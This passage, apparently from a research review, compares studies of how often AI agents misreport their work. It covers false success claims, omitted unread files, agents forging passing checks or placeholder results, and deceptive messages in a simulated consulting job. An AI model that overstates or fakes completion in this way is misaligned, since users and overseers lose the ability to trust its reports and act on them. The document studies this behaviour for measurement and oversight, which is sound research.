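| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews with an admission | 66 | 12 |
| Misleading reports as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, and the share of incomplete reviews that had misleading reports supports that. But reviews started with subagents were about a third less likely to end in a misleading report (last row), because more of them were complete.

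The increase from 80.7% to 93.8% came from the Claude models. The GPT models were already above 90% without subagents, so their rates could not rise much. Claude Opus 5's rate of 83.3% when it had to delegate is 5 out of 6, because it left only 6 reviews incomplete.

One possible reason admissions nearly disappear is that delegation eliminates the reviews in which an agent knowingly skips half the folder. Those that remain may mostly be reviews in which a subagent missed a few files and the main agent didn't know. Anthropic has acknowledged, in a document that Smyth and colleagues cite, that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the change this explains. If it explains most of it, the agents in the second column are more often being careless with other agents' reports than concealing their own shortcuts.

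### How far the OverclaimBench rates generalise

These rates call for caution mainly because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to produce the behaviour they wanted to study. Simpler folders did not do so reliably, so they used larger ones, nested the directories and spread the evidence across files. That makes sense for studying how agents misreport, but it means that the 67.9% doesn't show how often agents cut ordinary jobs short. Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all agentic tasks. The 80.4% may not apply to ordinary jobs either, since the researchers were looking for false claims of coverage as well as unread files.

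They also did most of this tuning with a Claude Opus model as the agent under test, which could have made the tasks unusually hard on Anthropic's models. But Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate, so any such bias can't have been overwhelming. All five tasks are reviews, and an agent that exaggerates how much it read won't necessarily falsely claim that its code works.

### Jobs that end in the wrong state

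Advani studied agents that had to change something, such as a customer's booking. Across the 9,876 tau2-bench conversations, about 36% of failures ended in a false claim of success. The share was 45% for airline customer service and about 47% for retail, but 3% (15 of 442 conversations) for telecoms.

False successes made up around 10% of all conversations in the airline and retail tasks, and 0.4% in the telecoms tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, so a customer who is told that a refund has gone through has no way to check. The telecoms tasks include fixing a customer's device, and the simulated customer can also act and see whether the fix worked. An agent that wrongly announces success is therefore likely to hear about it before the conversation ends. Telecoms agents also failed about half as often.

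This is among the more hopeful results in the literature, but it rests on one domain, and Advani presents it as an observation, not as proof that a second party prevents false claims. The telecoms tasks also differ in other ways. Advani's method detects claims of success partly by looking for words such as "refund", "booking" and "order", which probably don't come up much when someone is troubleshooting a phone. That can't explain the whole difference, because even if every telecoms failure that Advani couldn't classify were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline figure.

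The rate also varied widely by model. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in roughly 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Advani read this reasoning in the false successes and found mostly arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

The second dataset, from AppWorld, covers much older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. The agents write code to carry out errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and finish by recording either "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failures that Advani analysed.

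Advani's breakdown of these AppWorld records shows that the two agent designs recorded "success" 2,014 times and that 1,425 of those records were false, which works out to 71%. In tau2-bench, about 7% of success reports were false. Agents that failed a task were only about twice as likely to misreport it in AppWorld as in tau2-bench, but the AppWorld agents failed about three-quarters of the tasks for which they recorded a result, so most of their success claims were false.

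Agents also misreported a larger share of their failures on easier tasks. Across AppWorld's three difficulty levels, the false-success rate was 88.2% at the easiest, 76.0% at the middle and 70.1% at the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls, averaging 51 compared with 34. Advani interprets this as two different behaviors, with agents claiming success after a brief look around on easy tasks and after long exploration on hard ones.

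Another possible explanation is that failures on hard tasks are more obvious, for example because an app keeps returning errors. The differences between apps are consistent with this. Agents claimed success in 94.5% of failures on tasks with the music app Spotify, which mostly involve looking things up, but in 65.2% on tasks with Amazon, where they have to place an order or make a payment. A third possibility is that weaker models account for a larger share of the failures on easy tasks than on hard ones. The result covers only failures, and agents fail less often on easy tasks, so users could still see fewer false claims on them overall.

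### Tasks that are impossible or very hard

A researcher can also guarantee failure, as Guo and colleagues did in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2026) by giving agents broken tools, missing files or decoy sources. According to Smyth and colleagues, Guo's team found that agents will conceal the obstacle and report success. No honest report can claim that everything went to plan, so every run tests the agent's honesty, whereas only about one in six tau2-bench runs does. This design doesn't measure how often agents meet broken tools in practice, but it does happen, as in Zhang's case of the agent whose question tool returned nothing sixteen times.

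*AgentSWE* instead uses tasks that are possible but very hard. Each task gives a coding agent a written request to build another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. On the tasks that start from an empty folder, the coding agent sees two example cases, and the evaluators then run the finished agent on six hidden ones. Across 50 such builds, the average score was 11.2 out of 100, and 20 builds scored zero.

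Even so, the audit found relatively few false reports. The nine mentioned earlier were 15% of the 61 reports, with 6 among the 42 on newly built agents and 3 among the 19 on agents tuned to score better. If all 40 reports that did not admit a shortfall claimed completion, 22.5% of completion reports were false.

The audit's figure is low because its standard is strict. Eleven of the builds from scratch scored at least 90 on the cases the builder could see but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A builder that reports success after scoring 90 has evidence for its claim, even though the product barely works. Under Advani's end-state rule, many of these reports would probably count as false successes.

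Agents built by other agents also made false claims. In another group of tasks, the builders added features to existing agents, and 33 builds produced an agent that the evaluators could run. In 13 of them, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or saved state contradicted. One, an agent for documenting software, left four of its five required kinds of output empty on every hidden case but declared its run complete. A user may therefore read reports from an agent that another agent built, and checking the builder's report wouldn't reveal false claims in them. AI agents first labelled the data for this analysis, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

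### Tests that found few false reports

Two other studies suggest that false claims are rare, at least on small coding jobs. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave agents a small repository and a one-line instruction. Each repository offered a proper solution and a shortcut that would look finished, and a hidden check showed which one the agent had taken. Parikh tested 14 configurations (combinations of a model and a harness) 12 times each. Most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

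This is evidence against the idea that agents routinely fake their work, but it is limited because each scenario was run only three times. A configuration that misreported 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record over 12 runs. A clean record also doesn't distinguish honesty from competence, because an agent that does the job properly every time never has a failure to admit.

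Parikh also compared final messages with command logs, looking for agents that claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Most configurations did none of these, but Gemini CLI did one of them in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2. The agents did much worse when the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the OpenCode harness went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of their runs, while Claude Code and several others never did this. In Google's own harness, Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six runs.

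The other, larger study is *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), which tested whether a page of rules in a repository controls what coding agents do. Four agents each worked through up to 20 small web applications, in three steps per application. They did this with no rules file, with a real one, and with a neutral one of about the same length. Dhuri defined an over-claim as a message that claims completion when fewer than half of the hidden tests pass, and confirmed 13 such messages.

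The 13 misreports came from 549 steps and runs, a rate of 2.4%. Eleven were in the main set of 504 steps, a rate of 2.2%. The agent claimed completion in 209 of those steps, so 5.3% of its completion claims were false. The other two misreports came from a separate set of 45 runs, in which a file in the repository urged the agent to install an invented software package.

All 11 cases in the main set came from one agent, Codex CLI, working with the real rules file. One rule required certain requests to carry an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request. Codex CLI applied the rule to parts of the applications where the task hadn't asked for it. Dhuri's hidden tests never sent the key, so most of those tests failed. Codex CLI correctly reported that its own tests passed, and in each of the four affected applications its first message mentioned the new requirement.

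These were false success claims by Dhuri's definition, although Dhuri says the label doesn't mean the agent's statement about its own tests was false. The agent and the tester had read an ambiguous instruction differently, and Dhuri grants that the agent's reading is defensible. The agent's claim that its tests passed was true if judged against the transcript. One of the two remaining cases is also debatable, because the agent admitted in its message that its own tests were failing.

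In the same data, Codex CLI with the rules file passed fewer than half of the hidden tests in 12 steps, and it claimed completion in 11 of them. No other agent scored that low in any step of the main set. Dhuri's overall rate is low mainly because the agents nearly always did the work. Without the rules file, they passed 98.2% of the hidden tests by the final step. The test therefore provides very little evidence of what the other three agents would report after a serious failure.

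In all 288 steps where Dhuri's logs show which commands the agent ran, it had run the test suite before its final message. The crudest false claim, that tests ran when they didn't, therefore seems uncommon among current coding agents on small, well-specified jobs.

### Why the rates differ

| Test | Report counts as misleading if | Rate across runs | Rate given failure | Size of a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
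| Smyth and colleagues | it denies or omits that the agent left files unread | 54.6% | 80.4% | 17,000 to 381,000 tokens to read |
| Advani, tau2-bench | it claims success and the end state is wrong | 6.2% | 35.6% | one customer-service conversation |
| Advani, AppWorld | it records "success" and the end state is wrong | 57.7% of runs with a recorded result | 75.8% | roughly 20 to 50 calls to apps |
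| *AgentSWE*, builders | the builder's own records contradict it | 14.8% of audited reports | no comparable figure | building or tuning an agent |
| Parikh | the agent took a shortcut and reported the job as done | 0 of 12 for most configurations | no comparable figure | a one-line instruction in a small repository |
| Dhuri | it claims completion and under half of the hidden tests pass | 2.4% | 11 of 12 for Codex CLI with the rules file | at most 12 minutes of agent time per step |

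Much of the spread in the third column comes from differences in how often the agents failed. Smyth and colleagues picked tasks that agents usually leave unfinished, while Dhuri's agents hardly ever failed. Misreporting rates among failed attempts vary less, but they still range from 3% for all models together on the telecoms tasks to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna on OverclaimBench. The rate for GPT-5.2 on tau2-bench was 13%.

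Different definitions explain some of the remaining variation between the rates. If omissions aren't counted, OverclaimBench's misreporting rate among failed runs drops from 80.4% to 52.8%, and Grok's drops from 75.6% to 9.8%. Advani's end-state rule can count a report as false even when the agent sincerely believes it has finished. The *AgentSWE* audit doesn't count such reports, and its rate would have been far higher if it had treated every failed product as a false report.

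The prompt and the report format also affect how often tests find misreporting. OverclaimBench asks every agent to describe the scope of its review, so users can reasonably expect it to disclose any gaps there. In AppWorld, the agent must choose between "success" and "fail" and can't report partial completion or uncertainty. Dhuri's agents could write their reports freely. Codex CLI said it had completed the task in 74 of 108 steps and Claude Code in only 18 of 180, although both did most of the work correctly. An agent that rarely claims completion has few chances to claim it falsely, so some of the apparent honesty in free-form reports may only reflect writing style.

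Misreporting probably also depends on how easily the agent can check its work. A coding agent can get a clear, repeatable result from a test suite, and Dhuri's agents used one. An agent reviewing a folder of 519 documents knows how many it has opened only if it keeps count. A failed payment returns an error, while an incomplete search of a music library looks much like a complete one. This would fit the low rate in telecoms, where the customer does the checking, and the high rate in file reviews, where nobody does. But it is only a pattern across studies that differ in many other ways, and none of them varied the ease of checking while keeping the task the same.

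Task lengths are hard to compare because each study reports a different measure. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need very roughly 50 minutes to read OverclaimBench's security audit folder once and 19 hours to read its proofs folder. By METR's rule, though, much of that counts as a collection of short tasks. Dhuri capped each step at 15 minutes of agent time, and the longest valid one took just under 12. Parikh's metered runs cost about two dollars per configuration, or some 11 cents a run, so they can't have been long. In AgentSWE, the agents built from scratch had a limit of 10 minutes per case, while the builders worked for longer within a fixed budget. The two studies that found the fewest false reports therefore used small jobs, but those jobs were also easier to check and the agents seldom failed at them.

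## What do records of real use show?

Researchers chose the tasks in the controlled tests, so those tests don't measure how often people receive false reports in ordinary work. Logs of real coding sessions are better evidence for that. But nobody planted defects or wrote hidden tests for those sessions, so researchers have to work out afterwards which reports were true. Three teams have done this at scale. All three used the same public collection of sessions, but their figures range from under 2% to 37%.

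### What developers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and about 8,300 on the command line, mostly in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed candidate episodes, 29,896 in all. It then made a second pass to discard those that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

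Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. An episode can have several labels, and the only more common ones were violating an explicit constraint (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). In one case, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that 10 out of 10 items were in place and that the whole chain was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database had no column for it.

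Tang and colleagues couldn't identify a cause from the log for nearly half of the misreporting, so we can't tell whether the agent in those cases misread a result, didn't check, or knew its claim was false. Their method probably also misses some claims of work that never happened. The most common reason for discarding a candidate was that the agent might have done the work in a tool call missing from the log.

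The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents make false reports. Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.66%) than in editors (20.36%), but developers complained less often on the command line, with 0.051 episodes per user message compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying the two gives roughly 14 misreporting episodes per 1,000 messages on the command line and 27 in editors.

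Neither comparison shows which agents report more honestly. Command-line users tend to ask for more work in each message, and people watching the code change in an editor probably notice false claims sooner.

### Is misreporting becoming more common?

The evidence that unfaithful reporting is growing is weak, although Yang and colleagues cite this study when they call it "a common and growing concern". Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes of all kinds per user message fell, while misreporting's share of those episodes rose. The rate of misreporting per message is the product of the two, so it could have risen or fallen.

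Suppose episodes of all kinds fall from 20 to 10 per 100 messages. If misreporting's share of them rises from 18% to 27%, its rate falls from 3.6 to 2.7 per 100 messages. If the share rises to 40% instead, the rate rises to 4. Tang and colleagues don't report this rate over time, but they have released labels and session data that should let others calculate it.

Their fitted trend falls by about 0.12 episodes per message over the 15 months, which is large for a rate that averaged 0.132 in editors and 0.051 on the command line. If a straight line is a reasonable fit, the overall rate more than halved, and misreporting's share of episodes would have had to more than double to keep the rate of misreporting steady. I think complaints about false reports became rarer per message, but this is a rough inference from averages.

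Misreporting's share may have risen partly because the mix of sessions changed. Command-line sessions cluster late in the period, and misreporting makes up a larger share of the complaints in those sessions. If the command line's share of episodes grew from 10% to 60%, misreporting's overall share would rise from 21% to 24% even if its share within each kind of session stayed the same. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each kind separately. Misreporting's share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The share of constraint violations rose significantly in both.

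The fall in the overall rate has the same weakness, because command-line users complain less per message and their growing numbers would lower the average. The paper gives separate trends only for the shares, so they don't show how much the overall rate would have fallen without the growth in command-line users.

### How one dataset gives both 1.8% and 37%

All three teams used SWE-chat (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions from developers who install a logging tool made by Entire.io and publish the logs in their repositories. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

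Zhang found severe overselling in about 86 of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (1.8%). The rate was 0.1% in 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff and systems. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

Most of the gap probably comes from how Zhang defines "severe". A case is severe if it is flagrant, as when an agent invents a test result, or if it has serious consequences, as when an unreviewed change goes live. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions. Because avoiding false alarms was a priority, while developing the rubric Zhang also had GPT-5.6 Sol defend the agent as strongly as it could in each severe case and decide whether to overturn the verdict.

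One of Zhang's worked examples falls below that threshold. An agent deployed a missing navigation link and listed it under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Under the rubric, this is overselling but not severe, because the user could check by glancing at the sidebar. The rate for all overselling must therefore be higher than 1.8%.

Yang and colleagues flag reports for unfaithful claims of any severity. One report said that a list had "infinite scroll", when the user had to press a "Load more" button. Another contained a counting error that left the rest of its comparison usable. Neither error would cause an incident. By contrast, 57 of the 162 flagged reports contained three or more unfaithful claims.

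The studies' different units of measurement make the gap harder to explain. Zhang's verdicts cover whole sessions, whereas Yang and colleagues checked only one report per session. If they had checked every report, they would presumably have flagged more than 37% of their sessions.

Zhang is stricter than Yang and colleagues about untested claims, but excuses an agent that couldn't easily have given an accurate report. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent claimed that a message was missing because the tool never printed it in dry-run mode, and the user produced a dry run that included it. Yang and colleagues count this as an incorrect technical rule, but Zhang's judge might have excused it as a gap in the agent's knowledge.

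A third figure comes from Tang and colleagues, who analysed 5,785 SWE-chat sessions. The 1,221 misreporting episodes that Yang and colleagues started from appear to be the ones Tang's team labelled in those sessions. If so, there were about 21 episodes per 100 sessions, though one session can contain several.

| | What they count | What makes a case | Must the user object? | Result in SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
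| Zhang | sessions | a misleading claim that is flagrant or has serious consequences | no | 1.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | one report per session | any claim about the work that the records contradict or don't support | no | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | episodes | a misreport that the developer challenges | yes | about 21 per 100 sessions |

The first two figures are compatible. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in at least 162 of the 500 sessions they sampled, or 32%. If Zhang's 1.8% applies to similar sessions, about one in 18 sessions with an unfaithful claim contains a severe one. The 32% figure is the one a developer needs when deciding whether to check a report before relying on it. A company estimating how often a false report will lead to an incident should start closer to 1.8%.

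Neither figure is precise. With 435 reports, sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 42%, and Yang and colleagues do not treat their figure as an estimate for all of SWE-chat. The 1.8% may be too low, because Zhang found omissions harder to detect than false claims. A few users can also strongly affect such rates. In Zhang's companion measure of agents weakening checks on their own work, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases. The same rubric gave rates of 1.8% in SWE-chat and 0.1% at Transluce, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what.

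### What the false claims were about

The four categories that Yang and colleagues use for admitted false claims divide into eleven subtypes. A claim can belong to more than one.

| Category | What went wrong | Claims (of 339) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | The agent said that everything was done, but a required part was missing | 110 |
| | It promised behaviour under a condition that the code didn't handle | 71 |
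| | It treated an edit or a partial check as proof that a feature worked | 56 |
| Misreported observations | It gave the wrong outcome of a check | 21 |
| | It gave a wrong account of an action | 13 |
| | It gave a wrong number | 11 |
| Faulty explanations | It stated an unproven cause as fact | 25 |
| | It stated a wrong rule about how software behaves | 17 |
| Misattributed evidence | It credited work to the wrong feature, service or other object | 13 |
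| | It credited work to the wrong version | 12 |
| | It named the wrong source for information | 3 |

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was of the previous version, and the new build hadn't started.

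A check that the agent edited the file or ran the command would pass in both cases. To catch the error, someone would have to trace the page's request or compare version numbers. The largest subtype, claiming that everything is done, also seems likely to matter more as tasks have more requirements.

### What it costs to put them right

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the false report to the last work on the problem. On average, a case took 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, and a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times leave out the gaps between an agent's reply and the user's next message, so they don't measure the user's time.

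Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of a random sample of messages from other sessions. The share was still 30.7% without the messages that first raised the problem.

Much of this time and effort would have been needed even if the agent had reported its failure. Someone still had to find the right repository and push again for the pull request that never received its update. The false report added the time before the user noticed and the effort of working out what had gone wrong. Yang and colleagues don't separate these additions from the repair, and they have no data on false claims that nobody noticed, which could do less harm or far more.

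Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% of complaints of all kinds, the developer lost only effort or trust, with no damage to the code or the system. In eleven episodes, the damage was hard to reverse. They also report that agents corrected themselves in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, and in nearly all the rest the developer had to push back. The low rate of self-correction is partly a result of the method, because an episode enters the data only if a developer objects. An agent that corrects its own false claim before anyone complains is never counted.

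### What the logs reveal about length

Very little of this data comes from long unattended runs. Baumann and colleagues found that the median Claude Code turn (the agent's work after one user message) lasted about 20 seconds. Nine in ten took less than 90 seconds, and one in a thousand took more than 55 minutes. If all 229,000 user prompts in SWE-chat followed that pattern, about 230 turns would have lasted that long.

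Sessions can still be long if the user sends many messages. Tang and colleagues found a median of five user messages per session on the command line and three in editors, but 5% of command-line sessions had 59 or more. Even if such a session takes all day, the user is there throughout and sees a new reply every few minutes, so we can learn little from it about what an agent reports after working alone for three hours.

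None of the three teams gives a rate of false reports by session length or by how long the agent worked. Tang and colleagues break their episodes down by interface and month, and Zhang by model. Complaints would be a poor basis for such a breakdown because a developer can only object in a later message. The last report in each session therefore can't draw a complaint, although it may be the one the developer acts on. In at least half of the Codex sessions, the developer sent only one message, so those sessions couldn't contain an episode even if the agent's report was false.

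Users also have to notice that a report is false before they can object to it. Suppose that 10% of reports after short turns are false and users catch 60% of those, while 20% of reports after long runs are false and users catch 15%. Users would then object to 6% of the short-turn reports and 3% of the long-run reports, so the long runs would appear more reliable despite having twice the rate of false reports.

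Nobody has measured how a user's chance of noticing a false success claim changes with task length. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back about equally often whether or not the agent had written nearly all the code, so people who delegate more don't necessarily stop checking. But most of those turns were short too. A user who comes back after the agent has worked for three hours has more to check and hasn't watched any of the work.

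The extraction method may add a further bias. To keep long sessions manageable, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the beginning and end of long agent turns, with a limit of 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and 500 in very long ones. When they reran 30 sessions without cuts, the two sets of episodes overlapped by 81.8%. That is reassuring overall, but it doesn't show whether the longest sessions lost more.

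Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the post that inspired Zhang's study, describes a kind of use that these logs mostly lack. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, often runs agents autonomously for long periods on hard tasks whose results aren't easy to check. He says his use is unusual and thinks it probably makes overselling and similar problems both more common and more visible. His experience fits the idea that long runs produce more false reports, but it can't isolate the effect of length because the tasks were also harder to do and to check.

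### Whose sessions these are

The developers in these datasets are early adopters who work on public code and chose to publish their conversations with agents. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. Companies with private code, stricter reviews and older systems are largely missing, and their rates could be higher or lower.

SWE-chat is also missing some of the worst sessions. The logging tool saves a session only when the developer commits code, so the dataset excludes sessions where the developer discarded everything the agent did. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100. Some of those sessions may have ended because the developer caught a false report. A developer who believed a false report would probably commit the code,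 so the session would be in the dataset for Zhang or Yang and colleagues to find.

The SWE-chat results are also mostly about Claude. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues took from it, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses, and their other source doesn't record which model the developer used. Claude Code's share of SWE-chat sessions has since fallen, from 85% in the April release to 68.8% in the September release, as the dataset more than tripled. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Baumann and colleagues can't say how much of that rise came from better agents and how much from different users, and a change in the rate of false reports between the two releases would be just as hard to interpret.

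## Do agents misreport more on longer tasks?

Users probably do receive more false reports on long tasks, because agents fail at them more often and rarely notice the mistakes they make along the way. It is much less clear whether an agent that has failed is more likely to hide it after a long run than after a short one. Testing this would require changing a task's length without changing how hard it is or how easily the agent can check its work, and none of the studies below does this. In most of them, longer runs also differ in difficulty or in the kind of work, and in one, every run has the same number of tasks. Several also measure related problems, such as cheating or unnoticed bugs, rather than false reports.

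### Mistakes that carry over between stages

When an agent keeps building on its own code, an early mistake can spoil all its later work. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked this across 73 software features from the histories of real projects. They split each one into the 2 to 10 stages in which developers had originally built it. In one example, the agent first writes a command that starts a job, then writes a second command that calls the first and waits for it to finish, and finally adds support for files. The agent receives the stages one at a time in a single session, with up to four hours for each. Hidden tests check every stage, but nobody tells the agent whether it passed.

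The ten agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.7% of the first stages, but the whole feature worked at the end of only 28.5% of runs. Success fell from 44.4% of runs on two-stage features to 1.5% on features with five or more stages.

Agents usually run their own tests before finishing a stage. In 73.8% of stages, the last of these self-tests passed. Only 52.7% of those stages then passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of the stages where the last self-test failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the two figures were 68.6% and 68.1%, so the result of its last self-test barely predicted whether its code met the request.

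The self-tests were least reliable after an earlier failure. When the previous stage had passed, 28.7% of passing self-tests were for stages that failed the hidden tests. When the previous stage had failed, 75.5% were.

These figures describe tests. An agent that reports "all my tests pass" after a passing self-test has told the truth. If it reports that the feature works, the claim is false whenever the hidden tests fail, even though the agent had some evidence for it. *FEATUREARC* therefore shows how good an honest agent's evidence would be when it writes its report, and that evidence gets much worse once a mistake has gone undetected.

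One reason is that an agent that misreads a requirement will often write a test that checks for the misread version. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every acceptance criterion and passed, but its code failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the agent had already received a specification that explicitly stated the behaviour it got wrong.

Agents also did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Three LLM judges assigned these labels by majority vote, and a human who labelled a sample without seeing their answers agreed with them in 56 of 60 cases.

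The study comes closest to measuring reports in the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or predated them. In only 23 cases had it confirmed this by running the same test on the original code. The other claims are unsupported, though many may be true, since nearly half of the stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

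The length of the run seems to do little harm beyond these inherited mistakes. Among runs that had passed every earlier stage, between 66.6% and 77.7% passed each stage from the second onward, with no downward trend. Pass rates differed by only five or six percentage points between stages with and without context compaction, in which the harness summarises old parts of the conversation to free up space. The result of the previous stage made a difference of 47.6 points.

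That result may look better than it is for long runs that start well, because the runs that reach a fourth stage without a failure probably involve easier features and stronger agents. This selection could hide a real decline, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure seem to fall over time.

Even if agents stayed equally honest, their reports would become less reliable as a job grows, because they would more often be building on broken code. A rough calculation starts with 62.7% of first stages passing and applies the study's pass rates for each next stage, which are 70.2% after a pass and 22.6% after a failure. It assumes that agents end on a passing self-test equally often after a pass and after a failure. The share of passing self-tests that are wrong rises from 46% at the second stage to 54% at the fifth, and levels off at about 55%.

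A final report on a long job also has to cover more than the last stage. Of the 273 runs that passed the hidden tests for their last stage, 69 (25.3%) failed the test of the whole feature, so an agent that judged the whole job by its last stage would have been wrong about those 69.

### Unnoticed mistakes and faked success

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 recorded runs to see what happens after an agent's first mistake (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*). Most of the runs were tasks in a command-line terminal, and the rest involved fixing issues in real software or analysing biological data. Many of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, date from 2025. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run.

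After that first mistake, agents failed the task 69.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases their reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. Agents noticed mistakes far more often than in *FEATUREARC*, but in these runs the environment often returned an error message. When nothing had visibly failed, agents caught their own mistake only about one time in seven.

Mistakes also led to more mistakes. In the software runs, an agent got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The share of mistakes that were not consequences of earlier ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

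Rahman and colleagues also found that agents' errors in checking their work and declaring it done cluster late in the run. This is weak evidence that longer runs cause these errors, because agents do these steps near the end of a run, however long it is.

In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. An agent that based its report on the most recent output would therefore usually miss the failure, and so would a user who read only the end of the transcript.

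Some agents went further and faked their results by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. Rahman and colleagues saw this most often in open-ended, science-style tasks that had no automatic check. They give no rate by length, and the pattern doesn't point clearly to length as the cause. The biology runs averaged 10 steps, compared with 28 for software and 33 for terminal runs. If most of the faked results came from tasks like the biology ones, agents faked results most in the shortest runs.

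The software and terminal runs were about equally long, which makes them useful to compare. The software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, since a failing test would often expose the error. The terminal agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the environment, and they describe the contrast as directional because it rests on smaller samples. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Still, the comparison shows that runs with similar step counts can have very different chances of ending in an undetected failure.

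The study also shows a problem with using LLM judges to measure how misreporting changes with task length. The best of six judges found the exact step of the first mistake in 63.2% of the failed biology runs, but in only 26.8% of the failed software runs. If judges miss more in long transcripts, they will undercount false reports on long tasks. Here too, the runs differed in both length and subject, so the gap may not be due to length. The paper claims that judges also do worse on longer runs within each subject, but the figure it cites for this is still a placeholder.

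### Search agents that stop too soon

A search agent looks through documents or web pages for an answer that meets several conditions, such as a trip that fits a budget, a set of dates and a dietary requirement. Ko and colleagues (2026) studied what they call illusory completion, which *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) describes as an agent assuming that its answer meets the conditions when the evidence is missing or contradicts that assumption. When a search agent presents its answer as finished, it implies that it has checked every condition.

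Longer questions could make this worse, because each extra condition is another chance to leave something unchecked. But a question with more conditions is also harder to answer, so a higher rate of false answers wouldn't show that the agent had become more careless. *SearchAtlas* (2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring the fraction of a question's conditions that the searches behind the final answer covered. By this measure, an agent that checks nine out of ten conditions scores better than one that checks one out of two.

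The number of searches is a poor measure of task length for this purpose. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on the same questions and found that neither how much they searched nor the size of their context budget explained their accuracy. The agents found useful evidence early or not at all, and later searches mostly returned similar results. So a long search, like a high step count, may result from failure rather than cause it.

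Step counts also aren't comparable across different kinds of work. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), agents that control a physical or simulated body can fail abruptly on tasks with only a few steps, while web agents remain reliable at similar step counts.

### Deception over a series of tasks

Wang et al. and Rahman et al. mostly studied mistakes. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) studied deceptive messages in a simulated consulting job. An agent works through 14 connected tasks for a startup, from estimating the market to planning the launch. It submits each piece of work to a second model, which plays the supervisor and can send it back, for up to three rounds per task. Random events add pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrives within two weeks. A third model then reviews the history and marks each deceptive exchange.

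Across 11 models with 20 runs each, the share of exchanges marked as deceptive ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception was fabrication, with some concealment and evasion.

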